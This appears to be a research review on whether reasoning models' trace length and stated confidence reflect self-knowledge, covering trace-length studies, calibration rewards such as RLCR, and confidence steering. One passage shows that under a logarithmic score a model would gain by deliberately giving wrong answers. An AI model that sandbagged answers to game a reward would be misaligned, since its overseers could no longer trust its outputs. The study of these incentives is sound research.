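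The arithmetic problems show why that is a separate question. All six reasoning models that Han-yu Wang (not Hu's co-author) examined in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* solved every one of them. When Hu and Wang ran two of the same models, the traces still tended to be longer on problems that took people longer. If the models made no errors, errors can hardly explain the differences in trace length. Uncertainty that the models resolved as they worked could explain them, but the number of steps in each problem is a simpler explanation.

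### The dispute over whether tokens measure effort

The study led to three critical letters in *PNAS*, the journal that published it. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave similarly while working in different ways, as a bird and a car might. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that their claim concerns the rational level, meaning what a problem requires of an efficient solver, not the steps a solver takes. If so, all three views of trace length would predict the match, since long problems require more work whether or not the solver has self-knowledge.

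Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested the link experimentally by varying the trace length of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, from no trace to its high-effort setting. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. They argue that if tokens represented human-like effort, adding or removing them should have changed performance.

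That argument is too strong, because a person who checks an easy sum twice also spends effort without becoming more accurate. But the result suggests that reasoning helped little on average on those five tasks. If so, a policy that reasoned only where reasoning helped would have written short traces throughout, and differences in trace length on those tasks must mostly reflect something other than the benefit of reasoning.

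Vankov and colleagues also found that the model used about as many tokens on double-digit sums as on single-digit ones, although people took longer on the double-digit sums. This comparison used only 12 problems. Hu and Wang tested two gpt-oss models on 168 arithmetic problems at three effort settings. They compared addition with subtraction, sums without carrying with sums that need it, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. The models used more tokens on average for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. But the effort setting made almost no difference to trace length on arithmetic, so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 repeated three times. The results still show that trace length follows fairly small differences in the work a problem requires.

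Hu and Wang mainly tested whether the effort setting changes the match with human times. It made little difference, with a correlation across six tasks of 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its reasoning and that the setting only limits the total. However, they say that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length, and on most tasks it changed length only slightly. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

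Yueqing Hu's letter raised a different concern, that tokens may be scaffolding, text that helps the model produce later text without recording the computation behind it. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace can reflect how much computation a problem takes without describing that computation faithfully. This seems right for token counts. De Varda told MIT News that the computation probably doesn't happen in language. But the reply doesn't support reading "wait" or "maybe" as a report of doubt.

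Vankov and colleagues suggest that the models learned to match human times by training on data in which harder problems come with longer demonstrations. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), Yueqing Hu and colleagues report evidence against this. The average correlation with human times was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 but only 0.34 for models distilled from it. If copying long demonstrations produced the match, the distilled models, which were trained by copying, should have kept more of it. The difference in correlation was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and weaker models may match human times less well for other reasons. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would be a more direct test, because it went through reinforcement learning without first imitating demonstrations.

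The match between human thinking time and trace length extends to abductive reasoning, inferring the best explanation for some facts. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, chose abductive problems because their difficulty is hard to judge from their form. The match became closer when three models could explore several lines of reasoning. Arthur also found that people and models tend to make similar errors. This makes the match harder to use as evidence of self-knowledge, because a trace length that followed only human difficulty would also predict the model's errors.

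### Registering difficulty and allocating work

Han-yu Wang calls the tendency to take longer on harder problems difficulty registration. Deliberation allocation is how much further work someone does after running into difficulty. Two students may both slow down on the same exam questions but differ in allocation, with one moving on after a few minutes without progress and the other writing three pages and still getting the answer wrong. Allocation is close to control, but registration is a weaker notion than monitoring because it requires no internal signal of likely success.

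Han-yu Wang reanalyzed the data released by de Varda and colleagues. The main test used H-ARC, a set of 400 ARC puzzles with 4,091 human attempts. For five reasoning models, trace length correlated weakly with human time, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. For DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a separate reasoning trace, the correlation was −0.05.

The difference between right and wrong attempts was much larger. Cohen's d measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, here using the logarithm of time for people and of trace length for models. In the four models with the most data, wrong traces were longer than right ones, with d between 1.47 and 3.13. People's wrong attempts were very slightly shorter than their right ones (d = −0.10).

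Those figures partly reflect puzzle difficulty, since hard puzzles take longer and lead to more failures. Han-yu Wang therefore used item fixed effects, which give each puzzle its own baseline, so an attempt counts as long only if it is long for that puzzle. For example, a two-minute attempt is long on a puzzle that usually takes one minute but short on one that usually takes four.

With these baselines, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful traces were about 24% shorter. An analysis of people and models together estimated the difference at −0.66 log units (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50), so the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people.

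The baseline correction also removed much of the original gap. The models' wrong traces were about 2.2 times as long as their right ones before it and about 1.3 times as long afterward.

Han-yu Wang repeated the analysis on INTUIT, which asks for physical and social judgments about short stories, and on Cortes, a set of relational reasoning problems. In the table, a positive slope means that successful attempts were longer than unsuccessful ones, measured in log units and controlling for differences between problems.

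| Task | d, people | d, models | Slope, people alone | Slope, models alone | Model slope minus human slope, joint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | −0.10 | 1.47 to 3.13 (four models) | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | +0.07 | 0.59 to 1.42 | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Cortes | −0.31 | 0.82 to 1.96 | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

INTUIT shows the same pattern as H-ARC, but Cortes does not. The human slope in INTUIT is small enough to be due to chance. When Han-yu Wang analyzed the models alone, their successful traces were longer, and so were people's successful attempts. In the joint analysis, the model slope changed from +0.31 to −0.50, although the models' answers were the same.

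Only the baselines had changed, and in the joint analysis they came mainly from about 13,500 human attempts, compared with 348 from models. If moving from an easy problem to a hard one doubles human time but quadruples trace length, a baseline based mostly on people corrects for only half of the models' increase on the log scale. Since the models fail more often on hard problems, the uncorrected half looks like extra length on failed attempts. The figure of −0.97 for Cortes is the largest in the last column but the least reliable, because each model made only five to eight errors there.

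The shared baselines could inflate the H-ARC difference too, because trace length varied more steeply with puzzle difficulty than human time did. But the joint analysis does not fully explain the difference, because separate analyses still give a difference of about −0.51, with slopes of opposite signs.

### One answer per puzzle

Each model answered each puzzle only once, so the pooled model slope compares different models rather than right and wrong attempts by the same model at the same puzzle. If model A solves a hard puzzle in 8,000 tokens and model B fails it after 16,000, this counts as evidence that failed traces are longer, but B might have written 16,000 tokens even if it had succeeded. Subtracting each model's average length wouldn't fully solve the problem, because B may write unusually long traces only on hard puzzles.

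The comparison also rests on few correct answers. The four models with the most data each solved between 20 and 67 puzzles. In the pooled analysis, 67 of the 247 correct answers came from two other models, whose data Han-yu Wang considered too limited for more than descriptive estimates.

The direction of the model result is still plausible. Hassid and colleagues sampled each model several times on the same question and found that the shorter responses were more often right, though they used mathematics and science questions rather than grid puzzles.

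The human result has a similar weakness. The released data don't identify participants, so the analysis can't compare the same person's successes and failures. Careless participants who quickly submit wrong answers would produce the same slope as careful ones who recognize a hopeless attempt and stop.

People also had to build their answers by editing a grid, so their times include this work, whereas the models' trace lengths exclude the final answer. Finishing a correct grid takes longer than giving up early. When Han-yu Wang adjusted for the number of edits, the human slope fell from 0.24 to 0.13. People also didn't always disengage when they failed. The median number of edits was 16 in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter.

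### Why a model might persist while failing

A model that writes a long trace and still fails may have had no signal that it was likely to fail, or it may have had one but no reason to stop. Han-yu Wang's account of stopping, which applies Russell and Wefald's value of computation one step at a time, allows for both. Each further step takes a person time and effort, whereas an outcome reward does not penalize a model for extra steps.

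Suppose a model's current answer has a 2% chance of being right, and another 5,000 tokens would raise that to 3%. Without a token penalty, continuing adds 0.01 to the expected reward, so the model has reason to continue. Until it reaches the token limit, this holds whenever more reasoning has any chance of helping. A penalty of 0.00001 per token would subtract 0.05 from the expected reward, so the model should stop. In both cases, the model could know exactly how poor its chances are.

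GRPO also encourages persistence, because training sometimes rewards it and never directly penalizes it. When every response to a problem fails, the model learns nothing about giving up sooner, but when one succeeds after a long search, the update reinforces the entire search.

This explanation fits DeepSeek-R1, whose published reward had no length term. It may not fit the other models as well, since their training differed. DeepSeek-V3 complicates it further because its wrong answers on Cortes were also much longer than its right ones (d = 1.41), even though it writes no separate trace. Wrong answers can therefore be longer in ordinary text generation, without a learned decision about when to end a trace.

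Some evidence suggests that models can have relevant information and still keep reasoning. In the missing-number experiments, DeepSeek-R1 usually continued long after it first expressed suspicion. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports probe results indicating that models keep writing after they internally "know" their final answer, although a model that knows which answer it will give may not know that the answer is wrong. Failed Cortes traces also repeated more of their own wording than successful ones of similar length, which could mean either that the model didn't notice its lack of progress or that it had no incentive to stop.

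The persistence on H-ARC need not contradict Shojaee and colleagues' finding that models reason less on the largest puzzles. They compared average effort across puzzle sizes, while Han-yu Wang compared successes and failures after controlling for the puzzle. A model could reason less on hopeless puzzles and still write more than usual on failed attempts at a given puzzle.

Han-yu Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to the same model and sampling repeated responses to each problem. If accuracy rises with the budget, longer reasoning helps on average, even though many long attempts fail. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra reasoning is mostly wasted. This would measure the value of continuing, but not whether the model recognizes when continuing no longer helps. A second experiment could train copies of one model with and without a penalty on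 every token, then compare how much they shorten promising and failing attempts at the same problem. If the penalty mainly shortened failing attempts, the model trained with it would have to be using some sign of failure. Researchers would still need to check whether the original model already had that signal or learned it during the new training.

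## Comparisons with the confidence models state

If trace length reflects uncertainty, a model should reason longer on problems where it reports less confidence. The two measures could also disagree and still both be informative. Devic and colleagues found that combining length with stated confidence predicted errors better than either did alone, so each contains information about errors that the other lacks. A more direct comparison is to ask a model how confident it is and then check how much it writes.

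### Ratings before and after solving

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, using nine models, three of them from Anthropic. Each model first rated its chance of knowing the answer on a scale from 0 to 1, under a prompt that forbade any calculation. It then tried to solve the problem and rated its answer on the same scale. The 100 problems included text, programming and images.

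The ratings predicted correctness in most models. Ratings given before attempting a problem had an AUROC of at least 0.60 in seven of the nine models, though Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.53, close to chance. Ratings given after the attempt had an AUROC above 0.60 in all nine, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS reached 0.87. The result for Trinity means little because it solved only four problems.

Far fewer models gave ratings that were accurate as probabilities. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error was 0.13 for ratings given before solving and 0.11 for those given after. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was 0.47 and 0.53, even though the model's ratings before solving ranked problems very well (0.82).

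Cao and colleagues compared confidence ratings with reasoning length by dividing each model's problems into the lowest-rated 30%, the middle 40% and the highest-rated 30%. On average across the nine models, reasoning length did not consistently rise or fall with confidence. They conclude that the models have the information but don't use it to control their reasoning.

The results for individual models fit the paper's title less well. The Anthropic models often wrote less on the problems where they gave their highest confidence ratings, especially when they gave the ratings before solving. Several open-weight models did the opposite. Averaging the two groups hides both patterns. A model that writes less than its average on its most confident problems must write more than that average, on average, across the rest, which is roughly what the uncertainty view predicts. But the extra length may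 have been on problems with middling confidence, since Cao and colleagues report that no model consistently reasoned more when its confidence was low.

The difference between the two groups of models could come from ability, so the open-weight pattern isn't necessarily a failure of control either. Sonnet 4.6 solved 58% of the problems, compared with 27% for MiniMax M2.7 and 4% for Trinity. A weak model would often fail the problems it rates low however long it reasoned, so a short attempt would be sensible.

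The comparison also doesn't adjust for how much work each problem takes. A model may be very unsure how many objects are in an image but need little writing to answer, while a routine program may need a lot of writing even if the model is almost certain how to write it. With only 30 or 40 problems in each group, a few problems like these could hide a real link between length and confidence or create a false one.

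It is also unclear which text the length figures count. In the rest of the study, the model writes its reasoning as one field of a structured reply, and the prompt shows it its own earlier rating. If the length measurements used the same setup, they may have missed any separate reasoning trace, although seeing the rating should, if anything, have made it easier for the model to match its reasoning length to its confidence. The safest conclusion is that these models don't all reason longer when they are less confident. Testing whether a change in a given model's confidence would change its reasoning length requires steering its internal confidence.

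### A controller that acts on the ratings

Cao and colleagues then built an external controller that uses the model's ratings. They fitted a small classifier to the two ratings on the 100 problems, where they knew which answers were right. After each attempt at a new problem, the classifier decides whether to accept the answer or try again. A new attempt sees the earlier answers, their ratings and the reasons given for the ratings, but not the earlier reasoning. After up to four attempts, a separate call to the model picks one of the answers without seeing the ratings.

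They tested the controller on 1,859 expert-level science, programming and visual reasoning questions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Critique and revise the first answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Force a longer trace by adding "Wait" | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, then combine them | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
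| Controller using the ratings | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The controller was more accurate than making four attempts at every question, and it cost about half as much. Its gains came from the problems where Sonnet rated its first answer low. Accuracy on these rose from 16% to 42%, while accuracy on the highest-rated problems slipped from 67% to 64%. So for Sonnet, at least, low confidence didn't usually mean further work was useless. For example, one question asked in which present-day Vietnamese province the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. Sonnet rated its chances at 0.30 before solving and 0.18 afterward. It named a different province in each of its four attempts, and the final step picked the right one, Nam Dinh.

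These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the ratings, because the controller also gives feedback between attempts and has its own way of choosing the final answer. Cao and colleagues separated these parts on only 100 questions, where one attempt scored 44.0% and the full controller 47.0%. Retrying at random, with the same average number of attempts, scored 45.7%. Random retrying therefore achieved more than half of the three-point gain, and the remaining difference is about one question.

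Stopping decisions are better evidence that the ratings helped. When the controller accepted a first attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% with random stops. Sonnet's ratings therefore contain useful information that a single ordinary attempt doesn't use. But the model couldn't turn that information into a decision by itself. The classifier learned to do this from graded answers. A simpler hand-made rule, which favored retrying when the rating was high before solving but low afterward, scored only 42.0%.

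The ratings were much less useful for choosing between attempts at the same problem. Their standard deviation was 0.270 across problems, but typically only 0.048 across attempts at one problem. Choosing the highest-rated of four attempts scored 44.0%, no better than making a single attempt. But in Hassid and colleagues' experiments with other models, length helped distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. Stated confidence may depend mostly on the problem, while length also depends on how a particular attempt went, which would explain why the two predict errors better together.

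It would also limit what the ratings show about self-knowledge, because a model could produce a rating that describes the problem by recognizing hard questions in general. Cao and colleagues don't test whether a model's ratings predict its own errors better than another model's ratings do.

### Stopping at "almost certain"

Confidence can also control the length of a single trace. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Think Just Enough*, interrupted three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models whenever they wrote "Wait" and prompted them to rate their confidence on a ten-step scale. If a model reported "Almost certain", the program closed the reasoning tag and let it give its final answer. If a model generated the closing tag with lower confidence, the program replaced the tag with "Wait" so it would continue reasoning.

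On four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, this cut average length by 19% for both QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B and by 24% for R1-Distill-32B. Average accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points across the three models. The models had been reasoning well past the point where their stated confidence would have reached near certainty, so their usual stopping decisions didn't follow it closely.

However, a cut of about a fifth may not require much information. If many traces reach the right answer early, stopping at a random "Wait" could save a similar amount. Kim and colleagues don't report that comparison, but they do compare their method with instructions to reason a little, a moderate amount or a lot. Their method was nearly as accurate as the best of these and used substantially fewer tokens, which suggests that the choice of stopping point helped.

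The ratings were also coarse. Lowering the threshold from "Highly likely" to "Very good chance" barely changed reasoning length, because most ratings were already at the top of the scale. At matched points in the traces, stated confidence correlated at 0.33 with a measure based on the model's token probabilities. A rival method that stops on token probabilities saved more tokens on Qwen3-32B (31%) but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

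Kim and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with making the ratings reliable, because their method reduced accuracy more in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, than in the three reasoning models. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is much smaller than those models and has no separate reasoning phase to interrupt. One of the reasoning models, R1-Distill, also had no reinforcement learning of its own. The comparison may show only that larger models trained to write long traces lose less accuracy when those traces are cut short.

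### Stated doubt and the search for evidence

A model can act on uncertainty by looking for new evidence as well as by thinking longer. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) has models make a series of choices in biochemical tasks, where trying something unfamiliar can reveal more than repeating what has worked. The reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their traces. One analysis found that they carried out their stated intentions to explore, but the strength of the intention, as judged by another model, did not correlate with how rare or novel the choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered.

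All three correlations became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. In Cao and colleagues' results, Sonnet's ratings carried information that the model didn't act on. The models in the biochemical tasks explored more effectively with the tool, so they may instead have lacked a good enough signal without it.

*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, distinguishes between gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions but only modestly improved their choice of evidence. The better conclusions are therefore weak evidence that the models had also become better at working out what they didn't know.

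### Expressions of doubt in the trace

Models also express doubt without anyone asking. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined whether reasoning training increases the kinds of writing that accompany right answers. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some trained for reasoning and some not. GPT-4o marked whether each response showed each of nine behaviors. For a behavior $b$, they then calculated

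$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } b)$$

Acknowledging uncertainty was far more common after reasoning training. Depending on the benchmark, it appeared in 25% to 85% of responses from the reasoning models and 4% to 28% from the others. But its lift was negative, at −13.9 points for text models and −16.1 for models that also process images. Self-correction and testing alternative hypotheses also became much more common, and their lifts were positive but modest or close to zero.

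"Confidence calibration" had one of the highest lifts, at 79.6 points for text models, yet reasoning training barely changed how often it appeared. GPT-4o marked this behavior when a model's certainty matched the strength of its reasoning, but GPT-4o could see the correct answer. Marked responses were right 99.6% of the time, so the label may partly reflect whether the answer was correct. The result for acknowledged uncertainty is less prone to this problem because a judge can recognize an expression of doubt without deciding whether it was justified.

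We would expect a negative lift if doubt tracks likely failure, but a stronger test is whether doubt predicts failure among responses to the same question. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 250 MATH500 problems from Qwen3-4B and compared responses to the same problem. In the reasoning version, accuracy differed by only 0.6 points between responses that acknowledged uncertainty and those that didn't. In the ordinary version, accuracy was 9.4 points lower for responses that acknowledged uncertainty. Much of the pooled association in reasoning models may therefore come from harder questions drawing more doubt. The comparison records only whether a response expressed any doubt, so it would miss a relationship between accuracy and the amount of doubt expressed.

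*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that putting uncertainty into words lets a model keep gaining information when its current line of reasoning has stalled, and that this is central to strong reasoning and self-correction.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that 60 of 100 attempts go smoothly and 40 contain an error. The model expresses doubt in exactly those 40, and the doubt leads it to fix half of them. Responses with doubt are then right 50% of the time and responses without it 100%, a lift of −50 points, but the doubt has raised overall accuracy from 60% to 80%. Nyandwi and colleagues caution that lift isn't a causal measure. They also found that reasoning models recovered from detected failures more often than ordinary models on some benchmarks. On MATH500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of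 these cases, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models.

### Why a squared-error reward favors honesty

An outcome reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so training can leave it badly wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a term for it. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $c$ with its answer and gives the reward

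$$r = R - (c-R)^2$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last form separates the two incentives. Only $(c-p)^2$ depends on the stated confidence $c$, and it is smallest when $c = p$, so the model earns the most by stating its confidence honestly. It then earns $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

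The correctness term $R$ removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers. With the Brier term alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score of zero. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct, given with 70% confidence, would average −0.21. Adding $R$ raises that average to 0.49 and leaves the score for the deliberately wrong answer at zero.

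Other honest scoring rules can fail here. Under the logarithmic score, stating the true probability earns an average of

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

once the correctness term is included. This is −0.19 at $p=0.5$ and stays negative until $p$ reaches about 0.65. A deliberate error stated with 0% confidence still earns zero, so the model would do better to sabotage any answer with a lower chance than that. Damani and colleagues prove that a scoring rule with bounded penalties avoids the problem if the correctness term has enough weight.

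The Brier term also rewards a model for distinguishing questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of its questions and a 10% chance on the other half. If it can't tell which half a question belongs to, it does best by always reporting 50% confidence, for an average reward of 0.25. Reporting the correct probability for each question would raise the average to 0.41. This is a direct incentive for monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense, which the rewards for adaptive length lack. But the formula has no term for length, so a model could earn the maximum reward while writing equally long traces for every question.

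### What training on stated confidence changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They compared RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

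| Model and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, AUROC | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probabilities of the answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
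| Correctness reward, separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless for ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. Its calibration error was 0.37 at 63% accuracy, the same as if it had reported complete certainty every time. The probabilities of its answer tokens ranked the answers well (0.72), so on these questions they contained information about likely errors that the stated confidence didn't reflect. On mathematics, however, the token probabilities were almost uninformative (0.52), while a separate classifier reached 0.78.

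RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost less than a point of accuracy. Its advantage on the other datasets suggests that the model learned more than average success rates for HotpotQA questions. But its calibration error on those datasets was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

The RLCR model also wrote a passage about its uncertainty after solving, and its responses averaged 249 tokens. When Damani and colleagues told it to omit the passage, it used 113 tokens, compared with 92 for the ordinarily trained model, and its calibration error rose only to 0.09. When they asked the ordinarily trained model for the same kind of passage, its error remained at 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward and needed little extra writing. Responses from a model like this are longer partly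 because the prompt asks for a discussion of uncertainty, even when the model has very little uncertainty to discuss.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of $2c-c^2$ for right answers and $-c^2$ for wrong ones. These are the same values that RLCR's formula gives for $R=1$ and $R=0$. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 36%.

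A model that always gave 36% confidence would also have a low calibration error, but its average Brier score would be about 0.23. The trained model's was 0.166, so its ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Guo and colleagues conclude from the activations at the confidence token that training sharpened a weak confidence signal the original model already had.

### A marker for uncertain steps

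A confidence rating at the end comes too late to change the reasoning, so Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a special "uncertain" marker partway through its reasoning. Another program could then respond to the marker by looking up a fact.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0.0 |

If the chance of a right answer is $p$ with or without the marker, the expected reward is $3.5p$ with it and $7p-2$ without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. Like AdaptThink's choice of mode, this is a yes-or-no decision that doesn't require a calibrated probability, but it depends on the chance of being right, while AdaptThink's choice depends on how much reasoning helps. On the question about an official's birthday, a model following both rewards would use the marker and still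 keep its reasoning short.

The share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% across six sets of factual questions. The first marker could appear anywhere in the response, so the model wasn't just adding a disclaimer at the end. On a development set, a system that combined the marker with a probe of the model's activations sent 88% of wrong answers for a lookup.

Guo and colleagues also report that training raised accuracy from 17.7% to 28.5%, but formatting probably explains the increase. Only 58.9% of the original model's responses ended with the required answer line, compared with 99.9% after training. If responses without that line were counted as wrong, accuracy among complete responses fell from about 30% to 28.5%. The marker made more of the model's errors visible but didn't make the model better at answering the questions.

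### How GRPO can turn an honest score into overconfidence

A reward that favors honest confidence may not produce it, because the training algorithm can change what the reward favors. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traces one such problem to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can also magnify a small length penalty.

Consider an event that happens 80% of the time. A group of responses to one question gives forecasts close to 80%, and the Brier score grades all of them against the same outcome. If the event happens, raising a forecast slightly improves its score at a rate of $2(1-0.8)=0.4$. If it doesn't, raising the forecast lowers the score at a rate of $2(0.8)=1.6$. The average effect is

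$$0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 1.6 = 0$$

so the forecasts should stay where they are. But the scores within a group also spread out in proportion to these rates, four times as widely when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Each occurrence now pushes the forecasts up as strongly as each non-occurrence pushes them down:

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$$

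The forecasts move toward certainty in the more common outcome. Bereket and Leskovec found that this bias grows as the policy becomes more overconfident. Without the division, the updates were approximately unbiased and the trained forecasts were calibrated.

*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, leaves out the division for this reason. It proves for a simplified case that the division preserves the honest target only if scores have the same spread under every outcome.

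The same bias could affect a model's confidence in its own answers. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to each of 100 questions, gets 80 right and can't tell which. Each group of responses to a question would then be all correct or all incorrect, and the 80 correct groups would push stated confidence above 80%. When responses to a question give different answers, differences in correctness add to the spread in rewards, so the effect is harder to predict. The bias can be avoided in practice, since Damani et al. and Guo et al. both used forms of GRPO and got well-calibrated ratings on the tasks they trained for.

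It also cannot explain the near-certainty of the model that Damani and colleagues trained on correctness alone, because stated confidence did not affect that model's reward.

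## Interventions on confidence and on trace length

Even a strong correlation between a model's internal confidence and the length of its reasoning traces doesn't show that the model uses its confidence to decide how long to reason. Suppose unfamiliar geometry problems both lower confidence and lengthen traces, but through separate mechanisms. Confidence would then predict trace length, but raising it would not shorten the traces. To test whether the model acts on its confidence, an experimenter has to change the confidence while keeping the problem the same, then check whether trace length changes.

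Researchers can use activation steering to intervene on confidence in models whose internals are open. A model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers. Researchers average these lists over cases where the model is confident and subtract the average over cases where it isn't. Adding the resulting direction while the model runs pushes it toward the states it has when confident, and subtracting the direction does the opposite.

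### Steering confidence and declining to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used steering in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a four-phase study led by Google DeepMind. They tested whether models declined to answer, not whether models reasoned for longer. The models had to answer factual multiple-choice questions with a single digit and no reasoning.

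Phase 1 measured confidence. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two larger open models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, answered 1,000 questions with four options each. The probability of the chosen digit gives a measure of confidence, but raw probabilities tend to be too extreme. The researchers therefore divided the model's scores for the options, $z$, by a constant $\tau$ before converting them into probabilities:

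$$\text{softmax}(z/\tau)$$

For GPT-4o, the best value of $\tau$ on a separate set of questions was 4.1. When two options have scores that differ by 4.1, this value lowers the probability of the higher-scoring option from 98% to 73%. Each model also rated its answer in a separate pass, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues modeled the choice as

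$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{Conf} + \beta_D\,\text{Diff})$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, Conf is the confidence from Phase 1, and Diff is GPT-4o's success rate on the question over 20 runs with the options shuffled. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the success rate, and also far outweighed the question's wording and how much relevant text a Wikipedia search returned. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%.

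Among questions that GPT-4o gets right equally often, it abstained more when its confidence had been low on that run. This comparison comes closer to holding difficulty fixed than most studies of trace length do. But GPT-4o was not very good at choosing which questions to skip. Its accuracy was 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer all of them. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions. If it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those with the highest confidence, its accuracy would have been about 94%, assuming that confidence is normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers.

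Phase 3, the intervention, used only Gemma because steering requires access to activations. The researchers built the steering direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. They ranked questions by confidence, measured as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% under the low-confidence push to 53.7% under the high-confidence one.

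Steering could make a model abstain more often by lowering its confidence, or by making it more cautious at the same level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate these two explanations for Gemma. They calculated the effect through confidence by multiplying steering's effect on confidence by confidence's effect on abstention. This came to −0.55 of a total effect of −0.82 on the log-odds of abstaining per unit of steering, or 67.1%. Changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision accounted for 26.2%.

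This split is less informative than it looks, because the supposed cause is almost the same quantity as the outcome. The analysis measures the shift in confidence as the change in the margin between the best answer and abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when that margin was negative.

The steering direction has a related problem. Kumaran and colleagues defined it using the same margin, so it could partly be a direction for abstaining. They chose this construction to capture confidence in the setting where the model uses it, but deriving the direction from Phase 1, where the model couldn't abstain, would be a cleaner test.

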